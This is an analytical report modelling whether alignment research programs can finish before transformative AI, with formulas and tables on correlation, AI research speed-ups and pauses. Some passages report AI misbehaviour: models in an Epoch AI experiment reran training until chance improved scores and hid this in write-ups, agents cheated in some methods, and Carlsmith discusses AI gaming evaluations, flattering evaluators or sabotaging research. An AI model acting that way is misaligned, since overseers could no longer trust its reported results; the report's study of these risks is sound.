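"Capabilities" in this table means research that makes AI more able.

| Cause | Deadline | Completion | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| More money and talent for AI as a whole | Sooner | Sooner, if some of it reaches alignment | Positive |
| A new insight into how learning systems work | Sooner | Sooner | Positive |
| Alignment work that also advances capabilities | Sooner | Sooner | Positive |
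| Faster arrival of the strong models that alignment researchers need to study | Sooner | Sooner | Positive |
| Staff moved from capabilities to safety | Later | Sooner | Negative |
| Accidents that slow AI and raise safety funding | Later | Sooner | Negative |

Alignment research and capability research both use computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a developer that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. In the paper's scenario, the total doubles in six months, and so does a fixed 5 percent share for safety, so growth brings both dates forward. Moving computing power from capability research to safety research makes the alignment program finish sooner and delays transformative AI, though the delay may be modest. Halving capability research delays the scenario's end point, originally 18 months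 away, by only 4.1 months.

The usual example of alignment work that advances capabilities is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers proposed it in 2017, and *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* notes that five years later it proved crucial for making language models useful. *Dual-useness is a ratio* recommends judging such work by how much it shortens timelines compared with how much it improves the chance of success. The post argues that RLHF does poorly by that standard because it helps a lot with the alignment that commercial products need but not much with stopping a superintelligence from killing everyone.

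In the running example, this ratio has a break-even point. A program's chance under a constant hazard depends only on hazard multiplied by duration, so work that raises the hazard by 10 percent must make the program at least 10 percent faster to avoid lowering its chance. If the work raises the hazard from 0.2 to 0.22 without speeding up the slow program, that program's chance of finishing in time falls from 13.5 to 11 percent. The fast program's chance also falls, from 61 to 58 percent. Because the higher hazard lowers the chance of every program the work doesn't help, breaking even for one program isn't enough to justify the work.

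In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe a case for racing, which they oppose. Part of that case is that alignment research has to wait for stronger models, because results from weak systems may not carry over to strong ones. Slowing AI would then slow alignment research too. How much this matters depends on the program. Interpretability researchers need networks to study, while a mathematician working on agent foundations can often proceed without them. Stronger AI could also do some of the research itself, which is a separate effect.

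The sign for accidents is the least certain in the table. An accident might persuade a government to fund safety research, but it might also lead to restrictions on anyone who works with strong models, including alignment researchers. Such restrictions would move both dates later, making the correlation positive.

### When both kinds of research speed up

A cause may move both dates in the same direction but move one much further than the other. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued that faster growth is probably bad for alignment even though it speeds up alignment research. He thought extra money and people would help AI developers more, because they can combine many separate pieces of work and gain more from raw computing power, while alignment depends more on insights that build on one another.

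One reader replied that if a slowdown leaves everyone's share of the work unchanged, the alignment program and transformative AI both arrive later. Another suspected that money would help alignment research more than chip research, which, unlike alignment research, already had as much as it could use.

Nate Soares, in *A note about differential technological development*, gives a simple model of the work that money can't speed up. Suppose alignment takes 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year pieces, but the other 100 form four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people join. If AGI is 26 years away, work that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if that work completes all 900 parallel person-years. Soares expects that adding many researchers once AGI is near will help little, because progress in fields such as physics has often had to wait for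 a new generation to rethink the basic concepts.

To see how much these differences matter in the running example, suppose a boom and a slump in AI are equally likely. The boom doubles the hazard to 0.4 a year, and the slump halves it to 0.1. The programs' speed may change too.

| How the programs' speed responds | Slow program's chance | Fast program's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times slower in a boom, 1.2 times faster in a slump | 22% | 56% |
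| No change | 19% | 57% |
| 1.2 times faster in a boom, 1.2 times slower in a slump | 17% | 59% |
| Twice as fast in a boom, half as fast in a slump | 13.5% | 61% |

The slow program does worse the more closely its speed follows that of AI. At a steady speed, its chance of finishing in time is 37 percent in a slump and 2 percent in a boom. If its speed follows AI's completely, the chance is 13.5 percent in both, so it loses 23 percentage points in the slump and gains about 12 in the boom. The fast program loses 17 points in the slump but gains 24 in the boom.

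### The formula for two lognormal dates

For two lognormal dates, the earlier formula needs one more term:

P(R < T) = Φ( ln(m_T / m_R) / √(σ_T² + σ_R² − 2ρσ_Tσ_R) ).

Here ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of the two dates, and lies between −1 and 1. The program finishes in time when ln T − ln R is greater than zero. This difference follows a bell curve whose center depends only on the medians and whose standard deviation is the square root in the formula. A positive ρ narrows the curve without moving its center.

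In this example, the deadline has a median of 3.5 years and a σ of 1, and both programs have a σ of 0.5. For the slow program, ln(3.5/10) is −1.05. With ρ at zero, the square root is 1.12 and the chance is Φ(−0.94), or 17 percent. With ρ at 0.6, the square root falls to 0.81 and the chance is Φ(−1.30), or 10 percent.

| Correlation ρ | Slow program's chance | Fast program's chance |
|---|---|---|
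| −0.6 | 22% | 60% |
| −0.3 | 20% | 61% |
| 0 | 17% | 62% |
| 0.3 | 14% | 64% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 66% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 72% |

A program expected to finish after transformative AI arrives can finish first only if the gap between the two dates turns out very different from expected. Positive correlation between the dates makes this less likely, because whatever delays transformative AI tends to delay the program too. The fast program is expected to finish before transformative AI arrives, so a more predictable gap improves its chance of finishing in time.

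If the medians are equal, the chance that the program finishes first is 50 percent whatever the correlation. *A new unit-bimodal distribution based on correlated Birnbaum-Saunders random variables* (2024) derives the same result for another distribution of waiting times. *Safety timelines* treats the two dates as independent in its 59 percent estimate. Because that estimate is above 50 percent, a positive correlation would probably have raised it.

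The table changes ρ while holding each date's forecast fixed. Someone who discovers a new common cause might also need to widen both forecasts, which can raise the slow program's chance of finishing in time. But if the cause multiplies both dates by the same factor, the factor cancels out and the program's chance doesn't change.

### Correlation that comes from ignorance

Two dates can be correlated even if no future event moves them both, because both may depend on an existing fact that we don't know. For example, if intelligence is simpler than people feared, both building AI and understanding it may take less time. Since we don't know how simple it is, our estimates of the two dates should rise and fall together. *Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research (timelines 2 of ?)* quotes johnswentworth on a similar unknown, the properties of the first AI architecture to take off, which would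 affect both when AI arrives and how quickly it then improves.

The source of the correlation doesn't affect P(R < T), but it does affect what a change in the deadline would achieve. Suppose ρ is 0.6 and comes entirely from uncertainty about how hard intelligence is. A forecaster who learns that the deadline is 10 years away, instead of the expected 3.5, also learns that the problem is probably hard. The forecaster should then raise the slow program's median from 10 years to 13.7, which gives it a 22 percent chance of finishing in time.

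Now suppose a law sets the deadline at 10 years. The law provides no evidence about how hard intelligence is, so the program's median stays at 10 years and its chance of finishing in time is 50 percent. If the correlation instead came from a need to study stronger models, the law might delay the program as well. A forecaster should therefore record which part of ρ is causal before using ρ to judge a policy.

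### Choosing a correlation without data

Nobody can measure ρ directly, because neither event has happened yet, and AI benchmark scores provide only limited evidence about it. According to *Safetywashing* (2024), a meta-analysis of safety benchmarks, developers can improve a safety score that is highly correlated with general ability just by making models more capable. This supports a positive link between the two kinds of progress as benchmarks measure them, but the paper warns that such scores can rise without any reduction in overall risk.

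Benchmark correlations can also be unstable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared a test of whether models recognize harmless behavior with a test of whether they refuse to carry out harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but +0.02 across 18. A quarter of random groups of seven had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Models with more general knowledge tended to do better at ordinary tasks (+0.60), but they also tended to blackmail and leak more in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 with good behavior). Even a stable correlation across models would not measure ρ, which describes how the two dates vary together across possible futures.

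Forecasters therefore have to use judgment. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) faced a similar problem in *Timelines Forecast* when they estimated how long AI would take to overcome several obstacles to superhuman coding. They expected the difficulties to be linked, so they drew most of these times with a correlation of 0.7. That figure is for obstacles within AI development, and there is no strong reason to use it for the link between the AI and alignment dates.

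It is easier to judge the common causes one at a time and calculate ρ from them:

1. List the common causes, and merge any that overlap. Money and computing power, for example, should count once if the money is mostly spent on chips.
2. For each cause, estimate how far a typical change (one standard deviation) would move the logarithm of each date. Call these the cause's *loadings*, a for completion and b for the deadline, with a positive sign for later and a negative sign for sooner.
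3. In each run of the simulation, draw one number Z from a standard bell curve for each cause, and use the same number for both dates.
4. Add a separate random term to each date, just large enough to bring its total spread up to σ_R or σ_T.
5. Count the share of runs in which completion comes first.

In symbols,

ln R = ln m_R + Σ aᵢZᵢ + e_R,

ln T = ln m_T + Σ bᵢZᵢ + e_T,

where e_R and e_T are the separate terms. If the causes are independent of one another, the correlation is

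ρ = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (σ_Rσ_T).

This example uses the same spreads as before, 1 for the deadline and 0.5 for the slow program:

| Cause | Loading on deadline (b) | Loading on completion (a) | Contribution to ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less money and talent in AI | 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| Learning systems harder to understand than expected | 0.4 | 0.25 | +0.2 |
| More serious accidents | 0.25 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Total | | | 0.3 |

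A loading of 0.5 multiplies the time until the date by e^0.5, so a typical shortage of money and talent would put the deadline 65 percent further away. The same shortage would lengthen the slow program by only 22 percent, as we'd expect if much of its work can't be done in parallel. To complete the forecasts, the separate terms need standard deviations of 0.73 for the deadline and 0.33 for the program.

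The loadings are invented, so the result needs a range. Halving the first two contributions and doubling the one from accidents brings ρ to zero, while doubling the first two and halving the one from accidents brings it to 0.75. Across those values, the slow program's chance ranges from 7 to 17 percent, with a central estimate of 14. If the fast program has the same loadings, its chance ranges from 62 to 68 percent, with a central estimate of 64.

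Engineers also use shared factors to model two parts of a product that wear out together. *Bivariate inverse Gaussian degradation processes with shared random effects* (2026) first calculates the chance that a product survives for a given value of the shared factor, then averages over all possible values. The boom and slump calculation did the same with only two values. For a simple model, this is quicker than drawing both dates at random, and it shows how much each possible future contributes to the program's chance of finishing in time.

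Readers can check the shared-factor answer by estimating the ratio of the two lengths of time directly. *Understanding how hard alignment is may be the most...* measures the difficulty of alignment with a similar ratio, dividing the years needed to build AGI that people are more than 95 percent confident is safe by the years until AGI arrives in the world as it is. With our medians, the slow program typically takes 2.9 times as long as the time available. If ρ is zero, the true ratio has about a two-thirds chance of lying between 0.9 and 8.7. If ρ is 0.6, that range narrows to between 1.3 and 6.4. Someone who finds the range for zero correlation much too wide is assuming a positive correlation.

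When the forecasts aren't lognormal, a *copula* can add correlation without changing the shape of either one. Perrier (2025) proposes copulas and simulation for modeling linked AI risks. The simplest version, which Lifland and Jurkovic used, draws two correlated numbers from a bell curve, converts each to a percentile, and takes the date at that percentile in the corresponding forecast. This works even when a forecast is only available as a histogram on a website.

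The shape of the forecast can greatly change how much correlation matters. If the slow program has a median of 10 years and a σ of 0.5, raising the correlation from 0 to 1 lowers its chance of finishing in time from 23 to 19 percent under the earlier mixture, in which current AI trends have a 70 percent chance of continuing. With the lognormal deadline, the same change lowers it from 17 to 2 percent. The effect is smaller under the mixture because some of its deadlines are so far away that even a program running late can often meet them.

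### Does correlation rescue slow programs?

Good news about alignment helps a program finish in time only to the extent that it shortens the program proportionally more than it shortens the time until AI. People sometimes hope that if AI arrives early because intelligence is simple, alignment will turn out to be simple too. If this simplicity halves both medians in the lognormal example, to 1.75 years for the deadline and 5 for the slow program, the program's chance of finishing in time is still 10 percent with ρ at 0.6, because the ratio of the medians hasn't changed. If only the program's median were halved, its chance would rise to 33 percent.

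*How hard a problem is alignment?* reports growing optimism over about five years, mainly because language models turned out to have helpful properties and researchers made progress in aligning them. Its rough guess is still that only 10 to 20 percent of the work is done and that, given when superintelligence is expected to arrive, the work is not on track to finish in time.

We can also test the hope on the mixture. Each program below has an average duration of 10 years, but its duration depends on whether AI trends continue. In the last column, each program has the same possible durations and probabilities, but its duration is independent of what happens to AI.

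| Duration if trends continue | Duration if trends break | Chance with the link | Chance without the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.1 years | 5 years | 26% | 24% |
| 5 years | 21.7 years | 21% | 27% |
| 1 year | 31 years | 54% | 54% |

In the middle row, the program is twice as fast as average when AI comes quickly, as the hopeful argument assumes, but the link between its speed and AI's still lowers its chance of finishing in time by 6 percentage points. A program that takes five years usually finishes too late if trends continue, and the program is late more often if they break. The program in the bottom row has a much better chance, but only because it is 70 percent likely to need a single year. Its chance would be just as good if its speed were unrelated to AI's.

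A single discovery could also bring both dates at once. *Marshall-Olkin exponential shock model covering all range of dependence* (2020) extends a standard model in which one shock can make two components fail at the same time. Suppose completion has a hazard of 0.1 a year and the deadline 0.2, and that 0.05 of each comes from the same possible insight, which would complete the alignment theory and let companies build transformative AI immediately. Completion then comes first 20 percent of the time, down from 33 percent if the dates were independent, and the two arrive together another 20 percent of the time. If developers could still use the theory when both arrive together, the shared cause raises the program's chance of success to 40 percent; otherwise it lowers that chance to 20 percent.

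Positive correlation can greatly help a program that is already likely to finish in time, even if its median finish date is later than the median deadline. The contrived program from the start of the report, which takes either 1 year or 10, had a 74 percent chance of finishing first when the dates were independent. If its breakthrough happens only when the deadline is early, the chance rises to 98 percent, because the quick finishes no longer occur when 10 years would have been soon enough. A slow program could benefit in the same way only if it had a realistic chance of finishing within a few years when AI comes early.

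## Allowing for AI that speeds up alignment research

A 10-year program could finish within a few years if AI did much of the work. AI companies already use their models to build better ones, and alignment researchers can use the same models. The 10 years in the running example assume today's pace of research, so we need a way to count future years in which much more research may get done.

### Effective research time

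The *speed-up factor*, v(t), is how many times faster research proceeds at time t than it does today. Adding up this speed over time gives the *effective research time*:

E(t) = ∫₀ᵗ v(s) ds.

If research goes at today's speed for two years and three times as fast for the next two, the effective research time E after four years is 2 + 6 = 8 years. A program that needs W years of work at today's speed finishes in time if E reaches W before the deadline.

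Suppose the deadline is 5 years away and AI helps only in the last year. The slow program has done 4 years of work by then, so it needs a speed-up factor of 6 to do the other 6 in the last year. Help that starts earlier can be much weaker, and a factor of 2 for all 5 years would be enough. If research speed doubled at the end of each year, the slow program would finish after about 3.4 years. The fast program finishes after 2.5 years without any help.

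If the deadline is uncertain, we can assume that AI speeds up the research during the final year before it, whenever that is. If the speedup is a factor of k, up to 10, the slow program finishes in time when the deadline is at least 11 − k years away. The table keeps the deadline's hazard at 0.2 a year.

| Speed-up factor in the final year | Slow program's chance | Fast program's chance |
|---|---|---|
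| 1 (no help) | 14% | 61% |
| 2 | 17% | 74% |
| 3 | 20% | 85% |
| 6 | 37% | 92% |
| 10 | 82% | 95% |

The current pace of research already reflects the help that researchers get from AI. Someone who bases a 10-year estimate on the pace of research in 2024 should shorten it to allow for that help, but someone who bases it on the current pace should allow only for further speed-ups.

### Work that AI can't speed up

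If AI makes most of the work k times faster but does nothing for a share f of it, the overall speed-up factor is

1 / (f + (1 − f)/k),

which stays below 1/f however large k gets. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If AI can't speed up a fifth of the slow program's work, the overall factor can't exceed 5. With the deadline 5 years away and help only in the last year, the program completes at most 4 + 5, or 9, years of work and misses the deadline. If the share is a tenth, the program can still finish, but AI has to make the rest of the work 13.5 times faster instead of 6.

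This calculation assumes that the work AI can't speed up is spread evenly through the program. Researchers may be able to do it first. In the slow program it amounts to 2 years, so they could finish it before AI help arrives, along with 2 years of other work. That leaves 6 years of work, all of which AI can speed up, and a factor of 6 is again enough. But some of the work AI can't speed up has to come last, because nobody can test a method on a developer's newest model, or persuade the developer to adopt it, before the method exists.

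Capabilities research has bottlenecks too. One reader of Kwa's LessWrong post about researchers' productivity at Anthropic gave the example of programmers who spend half their time on work other than coding. If that work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can at most double their output. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, improvements in automated coding matter less and less because the modeled company runs short of computing power for experiments. Better research taste still helps because it gets more out of each experiment.

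### Why equal speed-ups cancel

Faster alignment research doesn't improve a program's chance if transformative AI arrives correspondingly sooner. Suppose the program needs W_A years of work at today's speed, the deadline arrives after W_C years of capabilities research, and AI speeds up both by the same factor v(t). The program finishes at time R and the deadline arrives at time T, so

E(R) = W_A and E(T) = W_C.

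As long as research never stops, E keeps increasing, so R is less than T exactly when W_A is less than W_C. Neither amount of work depends on v, so AI brings both dates forward but can't change their order, however large the speed-up is and whenever it starts.

If AI speeds up alignment by a factor of a and capabilities by a factor of c, only the *relative speed-up*, a/c, affects the order. In the time that capabilities research takes to complete one year of work, alignment research completes a/c years. If both factors are constant, and the deadline's hazard would be 0.2 a year without the speed-up, the chance of finishing in time is

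e^(−0.2W × c/a).

| Relative speed-up (a/c) | Slow program's chance | Fast program's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 37% |
| 1 | 14% | 61% |
| 2 | 37% | 78% |
| 5 | 67% | 90% |

The two speedups don't fully cancel out when some delays stay the same length. With an 18-month adoption lag, for example, the slow program has a 10 percent chance of finishing in time and the fast program 45 percent. If AI doubles the speed of both kinds of research but doesn't shorten the lag, those chances fall to 7 and 33 percent. But capabilities progress also depends on building chips and data centers, which AI may not speed up as much as research.

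Published forecasts, such as the AI Futures Project's, often already allow for AI speeding up capabilities research. Comparing such a forecast with a program's length at today's speed leaves out AI's help with alignment research. Suppose the hazard of 0.2 reflects capabilities research at twice today's speed. If alignment research also runs at twice today's speed, the slow program takes 5 calendar years, and its chance of finishing in time is 37 percent instead of 14. Without either speed-up, the hazard would be 0.1 and the program would take 10 years, which also gives 37 percent, in agreement with the cancellation result.

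### How much AI speeds up an AI company

Some evidence about c comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of an index of AI capabilities. Since October 2025, scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

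METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more over the next year. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's figures that AI's contribution alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. In August, even their model's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance of an effect this large by November.

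The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR decided on AI's share.

Doubling a company's overall progress requires speeding up its researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why:

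1. Overall progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve roughly two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better algorithms takes research labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which the two matter equally and progress is proportional to the square root of labor. Labor therefore has to become 4 to 9 times as productive.
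3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore guesses that the figure is now about 10, close to the 12 that Anthropic staff informally report.

We can apply the same model to alignment. If AI makes research labor 9 times as productive, a program goes 9^α times as fast, where α measures how much the work depends on labor instead of computing power. With an α of 0.5, as in Cotra's model of algorithm research, the program goes 3 times as fast. Mathematical work that needs no experiments has an α of 1 and could go 9 times as fast. If AI were as good at theory as at coding and running experiments, a theory program could therefore speed up much more than capabilities research.

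This advantage might shrink over time. In the AI Futures Project's account of its model, Lifland suggests that companies with vast amounts of AI labor could shift to capabilities research that needs less computing power.

### Research that AI does alone

METR's estimate is for a company where people and AI work together. AI has done much worse when it has had to carry out a whole research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a new training method. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent method in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers developed that method, and neither model had seen it.

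Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15 percent after adjusting for slower training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups hid or barely mentioned this. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper during training still couldn't fully match its result, so the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

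Other tests found similar limits. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested agents on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on Epoch AI's own work, such as planning research projects, and the best model averaged 65 percent. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, but that none of six recent models met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task.

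In a much larger trial, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote and reviewed studies for twelve weeks. Maier (2026) reports in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that the agents checked work reliably when they ran the code but had few new ideas.

These results are compatible with METR's. AI can double a company's pace by writing code and running experiments while people choose the questions and check the answers. But if people have to keep doing those tasks, the time they take will limit any further speed-up (Amdahl's law). The limit may not last long, since Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier.

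### Mathematical proofs

AI has done much better in mathematics. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two long-standing assumptions about how fast computers can find three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and how fast they can find the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. According to a note by Vassilevska Williams on the write-up, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened. In November, AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, long the most famous open problem about prime numbers.

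These proofs are good news for theory-heavy alignment programs, but in both cases mathematicians had stated the problem exactly before the AI started working on it. In agent foundations, much of the work is deciding what to prove. A computer can check that a theorem about agents follows from its assumptions, but it can't check that those assumptions describe the AI systems companies will build. The proofs therefore matter most to programs with many precise but unproved statements, which may include research on formal guarantees.

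### Experiments on automated alignment research

Two experiments have tested AI on alignment problems directly. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents try to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. People will face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI more capable than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it reaches its full ability.

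According to Anthropic, two human researchers spent seven days refining four of the most promising existing methods and reached 0.23. The AI agents reached 0.97 after five more days, for about $18,000. However, The Decoder reports that the gain vanished in production.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes the second experiment, which covered ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception and flattery. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and shared their results. Each trial took about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a run lasted up to 48 hours. The best methods reduced all ten behaviors, including on a test the agents had never seen.

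Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the behaviors. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

The comparison is biased toward the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods, so it was partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues also flagged cheating in 2.4 percent of the 1,601 methods, but in none of the methods they reported as best.

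In another, more realistic test, Claude Sonnet 5 created data to train an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet raised that version's alignment score to 65 percent, close to the 72 percent of the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training.

These experiments show that AI can greatly speed up alignment work when a quick test measures success, but they give less reason to expect a high speed-up relative to capabilities research. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when an AI works for days, so each test would take much longer. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

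### Carlsmith's argument about evaluation

In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith gives a more general reason to worry about the relative speed-up. If people can tell good research from bad, they can train AI on their judgments and correct its mistakes. Otherwise, the AI may learn to cheat on tests or tell evaluators what they want to hear, or it may produce work that nobody knows how to judge.

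Carlsmith distinguishes research by how people evaluate it. Some research aims to improve a number, such as a model's accuracy at predicting text. Most empirical science takes more judgment to evaluate, but experiments and mathematics help settle disagreements. In *conceptual research*, which includes philosophy and some work on the nature of agency, people can evaluate ideas only by thinking and arguing about them, and they often keep disagreeing. Capabilities research and much of alignment research can rely heavily on numbers and experiments, but Carlsmith expects that building superintelligence safely will also take conceptual research.

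One reply is that people must be able to recognize good alignment research, or they could never have solved the problem without AI. Carlsmith answers that when people evaluate a colleague's work, they rely partly on knowing that the colleague is honestly trying to get it right. They may not know this about an AI, so they need to check its work more thoroughly. Checking is even harder if the AI might be sabotaging the research, especially when the work is conceptual.

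Another reply is that companies need to solve the same problem for business strategy, drug research and capabilities research, so they will put a lot of effort into it. Carlsmith finds this somewhat reassuring, but notes that the solutions might come too late, after AI has begun to speed up its own development.

Carlsmith also gives reasons for hope. Current models are decent at philosophy, and conceptual research doesn't have to wait for experiments. Automated empirical researchers could run many experiments on how to supervise AI, and people could then use the best techniques to check conceptual work. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building the first trustworthy automated researchers won't require major conceptual advances. Even so, those researchers may not have enough time to finish.

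In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) agrees that conceptual work is harder to automate because nothing clearly shows whether it is making progress. He adds that empirical alignment research needs nearly the same AI abilities as capabilities research, so companies will automate both at about the same time. If so, the speed-up for empirical alignment work relative to capabilities work should be close to 1, and trying to automate it sooner is not a priority. Cotton-Barratt counts designing good tests as conceptual work, so the agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment still depended on people for that conceptual work.

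A program is less likely to succeed if AI's results are hard to check. If people must check every result, and checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work without AI, the speed-up factor can't exceed 10. If they check less carefully, the program may finish with a serious mistake that nobody notices.

Suppose AI makes each program twice as fast, the deadline's hazard stays at 0.2, and there is a 30 percent chance that an undetected mistake makes the method useless. The slow program's chance of finishing in time with a working method rises from 14 to 26 percent (70 percent of 37 percent). The fast program's chance falls from 61 to 55 percent, because it had less to gain from speed. This calculation treats a flawed method as no worse than having none, but one that developers trusted could do more harm.

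### Which programs gain most

To compare programs, suppose AI makes research labor another 9 times as productive from now on. In Cotra's model, algorithm research would then go 3 times as fast and overall progress about twice as fast. If the original hazard of 0.2 didn't allow for this speed-up, it would double to 0.4.

| How much AI speeds up the program | Slow program's chance | Fast program's chance |
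|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 2% | 37% |
| 3 times, as with algorithm research | 26% | 72% |
| 9 times, if it needs no experiments and AI does the work well | 64% | 89% |

With a factor of 3, both programs have a better chance than without the speed-up, because capabilities progress also depends on training compute, which AI doesn't speed up in this model. If alignment and overall progress both went only twice as fast, the chances would stay at 14 and 61 percent.

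AI will probably soon greatly speed up projects that fix bad behavior a benchmark can measure, but these projects are often short enough to finish without that help. Much interpretability research is empirical, so AI should speed it up about as much as it speeds up capabilities research. Work on formal guarantees may gain the most, because it needs little computing power for experiments and a computer can check the proofs, though this gain depends on people first stating the right thing to prove.

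Agent foundations has the widest range of possible speedups. It could gain as much as any program if AI becomes good at conceptual work and people can recognize good results. If not, AI would bring the deadline forward without speeding up the hardest part of the program.

Many theory programs contain both kinds of work. Suppose the slow program needs 5 years to find the right definitions and then 5 years to prove theorems about them. If AI makes the proofs 9 times faster but doesn't help with the definitions, the program takes about 5.6 years. With a hazard of 0.4, its chance of finishing in time is 11 percent, which is less than the original 14 percent. Making the proofs instantaneous would only bring the chance back to 14 percent. Making the work on definitions twice as fast, with the proofs still 9 times faster, would raise the chance to 29 percent.

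## Adding pauses and slowdowns

AI help improves a program's chance of finishing in time only if it speeds up alignment research more than capabilities research. A *pause* could also improve that chance by stopping capabilities research while alignment research continues. How much it helps depends on how long the pause lasts, how likely it is, and how much of their normal work alignment researchers can do during it.

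### The effect of a pause

Suppose a pause of D years starts now and stops all progress toward transformative AI, so the deadline can't arrive until it ends. Meanwhile the program continues at a fraction q of its normal speed. If the program needs W years of work in total, it has W − qD years left when the pause ends. With a constant hazard h, its chance of finishing in time is

e^(−h(W − qD)) = e^(−hW) × e^(hqD).

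A pause of D years multiplies the program's original chance by e^(hqD), where h is the yearly hazard and q is the program's speed during the pause as a fraction of full speed. If the program finishes during the pause, its chance is 100 percent. With the running hazard of 0.2, a two-year pause raises the slow program's chance from 13.5 to 20 percent if it continues at full speed, and to 16.5 percent at half speed. The fast program's chance rises from 61 to 90 percent at full speed and to 74 percent at half speed. A six-week pause raises the original chance by about 2 percent of its value, which takes the slow program from 13.5 to 13.8 percent.

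If the pause may not happen, we average the results with and without it, weighted by probability. With a 30 percent chance of a two-year pause during which alignment research continues at full speed, the slow program has a 15.5 percent chance of finishing in time and the fast program has a 70 percent chance.

Under a constant hazard, the pause has the same effect if it starts later, as long as the program is still running. A two-year pause that starts in year five would also give the slow program a 20 percent chance, but it wouldn't help the fast program, which needs only 2.5 years.

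The value of q depends on the research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or seriously deceive anyone. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models. His argument implies that q was low in 2023 and is high now for research that experiments on models. For a mathematician working on agent foundations, q would have been close to 1 in either year. It can exceed 1 if capabilities researchers join the program. If the slow program ran at one and a half times its normal speed during a two-year pause, it would have a 25 percent chance of finishing in time.

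### Why short pauses do little for slow programs

Assuming a constant hazard may overstate how much a short pause helps the slow program. The table compares the constant hazard with the earlier mixture, in which AI trends have a 70 percent chance of continuing. Both programs continue at full speed.

| Length of pause | Slow program, constant hazard | Slow program, mixture | Fast program, constant hazard | Fast program, mixture |
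|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 23% | 61% | 48% |
| 6 months | 15% | 23% | 67% | 54% |
| 1 year | 16.5% | 24% | 74% | 62% |
| 2 years | 20% | 25% | 90% | 84% |
| 5 years | 37% | 32% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 years | 67% | 54% | 100% | 100% |

Under the mixture, a two-year pause adds 36 percentage points to the fast program's chance of finishing in time and only about 2 to the slow program's. If trends continue, the slow program still has eight years of work left after the pause and almost always finishes too late. If trends break, it usually has enough time without a pause. Only a pause that lasts most of the program's length makes a large difference.

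People are probably also more likely to pause AI when it is advancing quickly. Suppose a two-year pause has a 40 percent chance of happening if trends continue and no chance if they break. The fast program's chance of finishing in time then rises from 48 to 62 percent, while the slow program's rises by a third of a percentage point.

### Slowing instead of stopping

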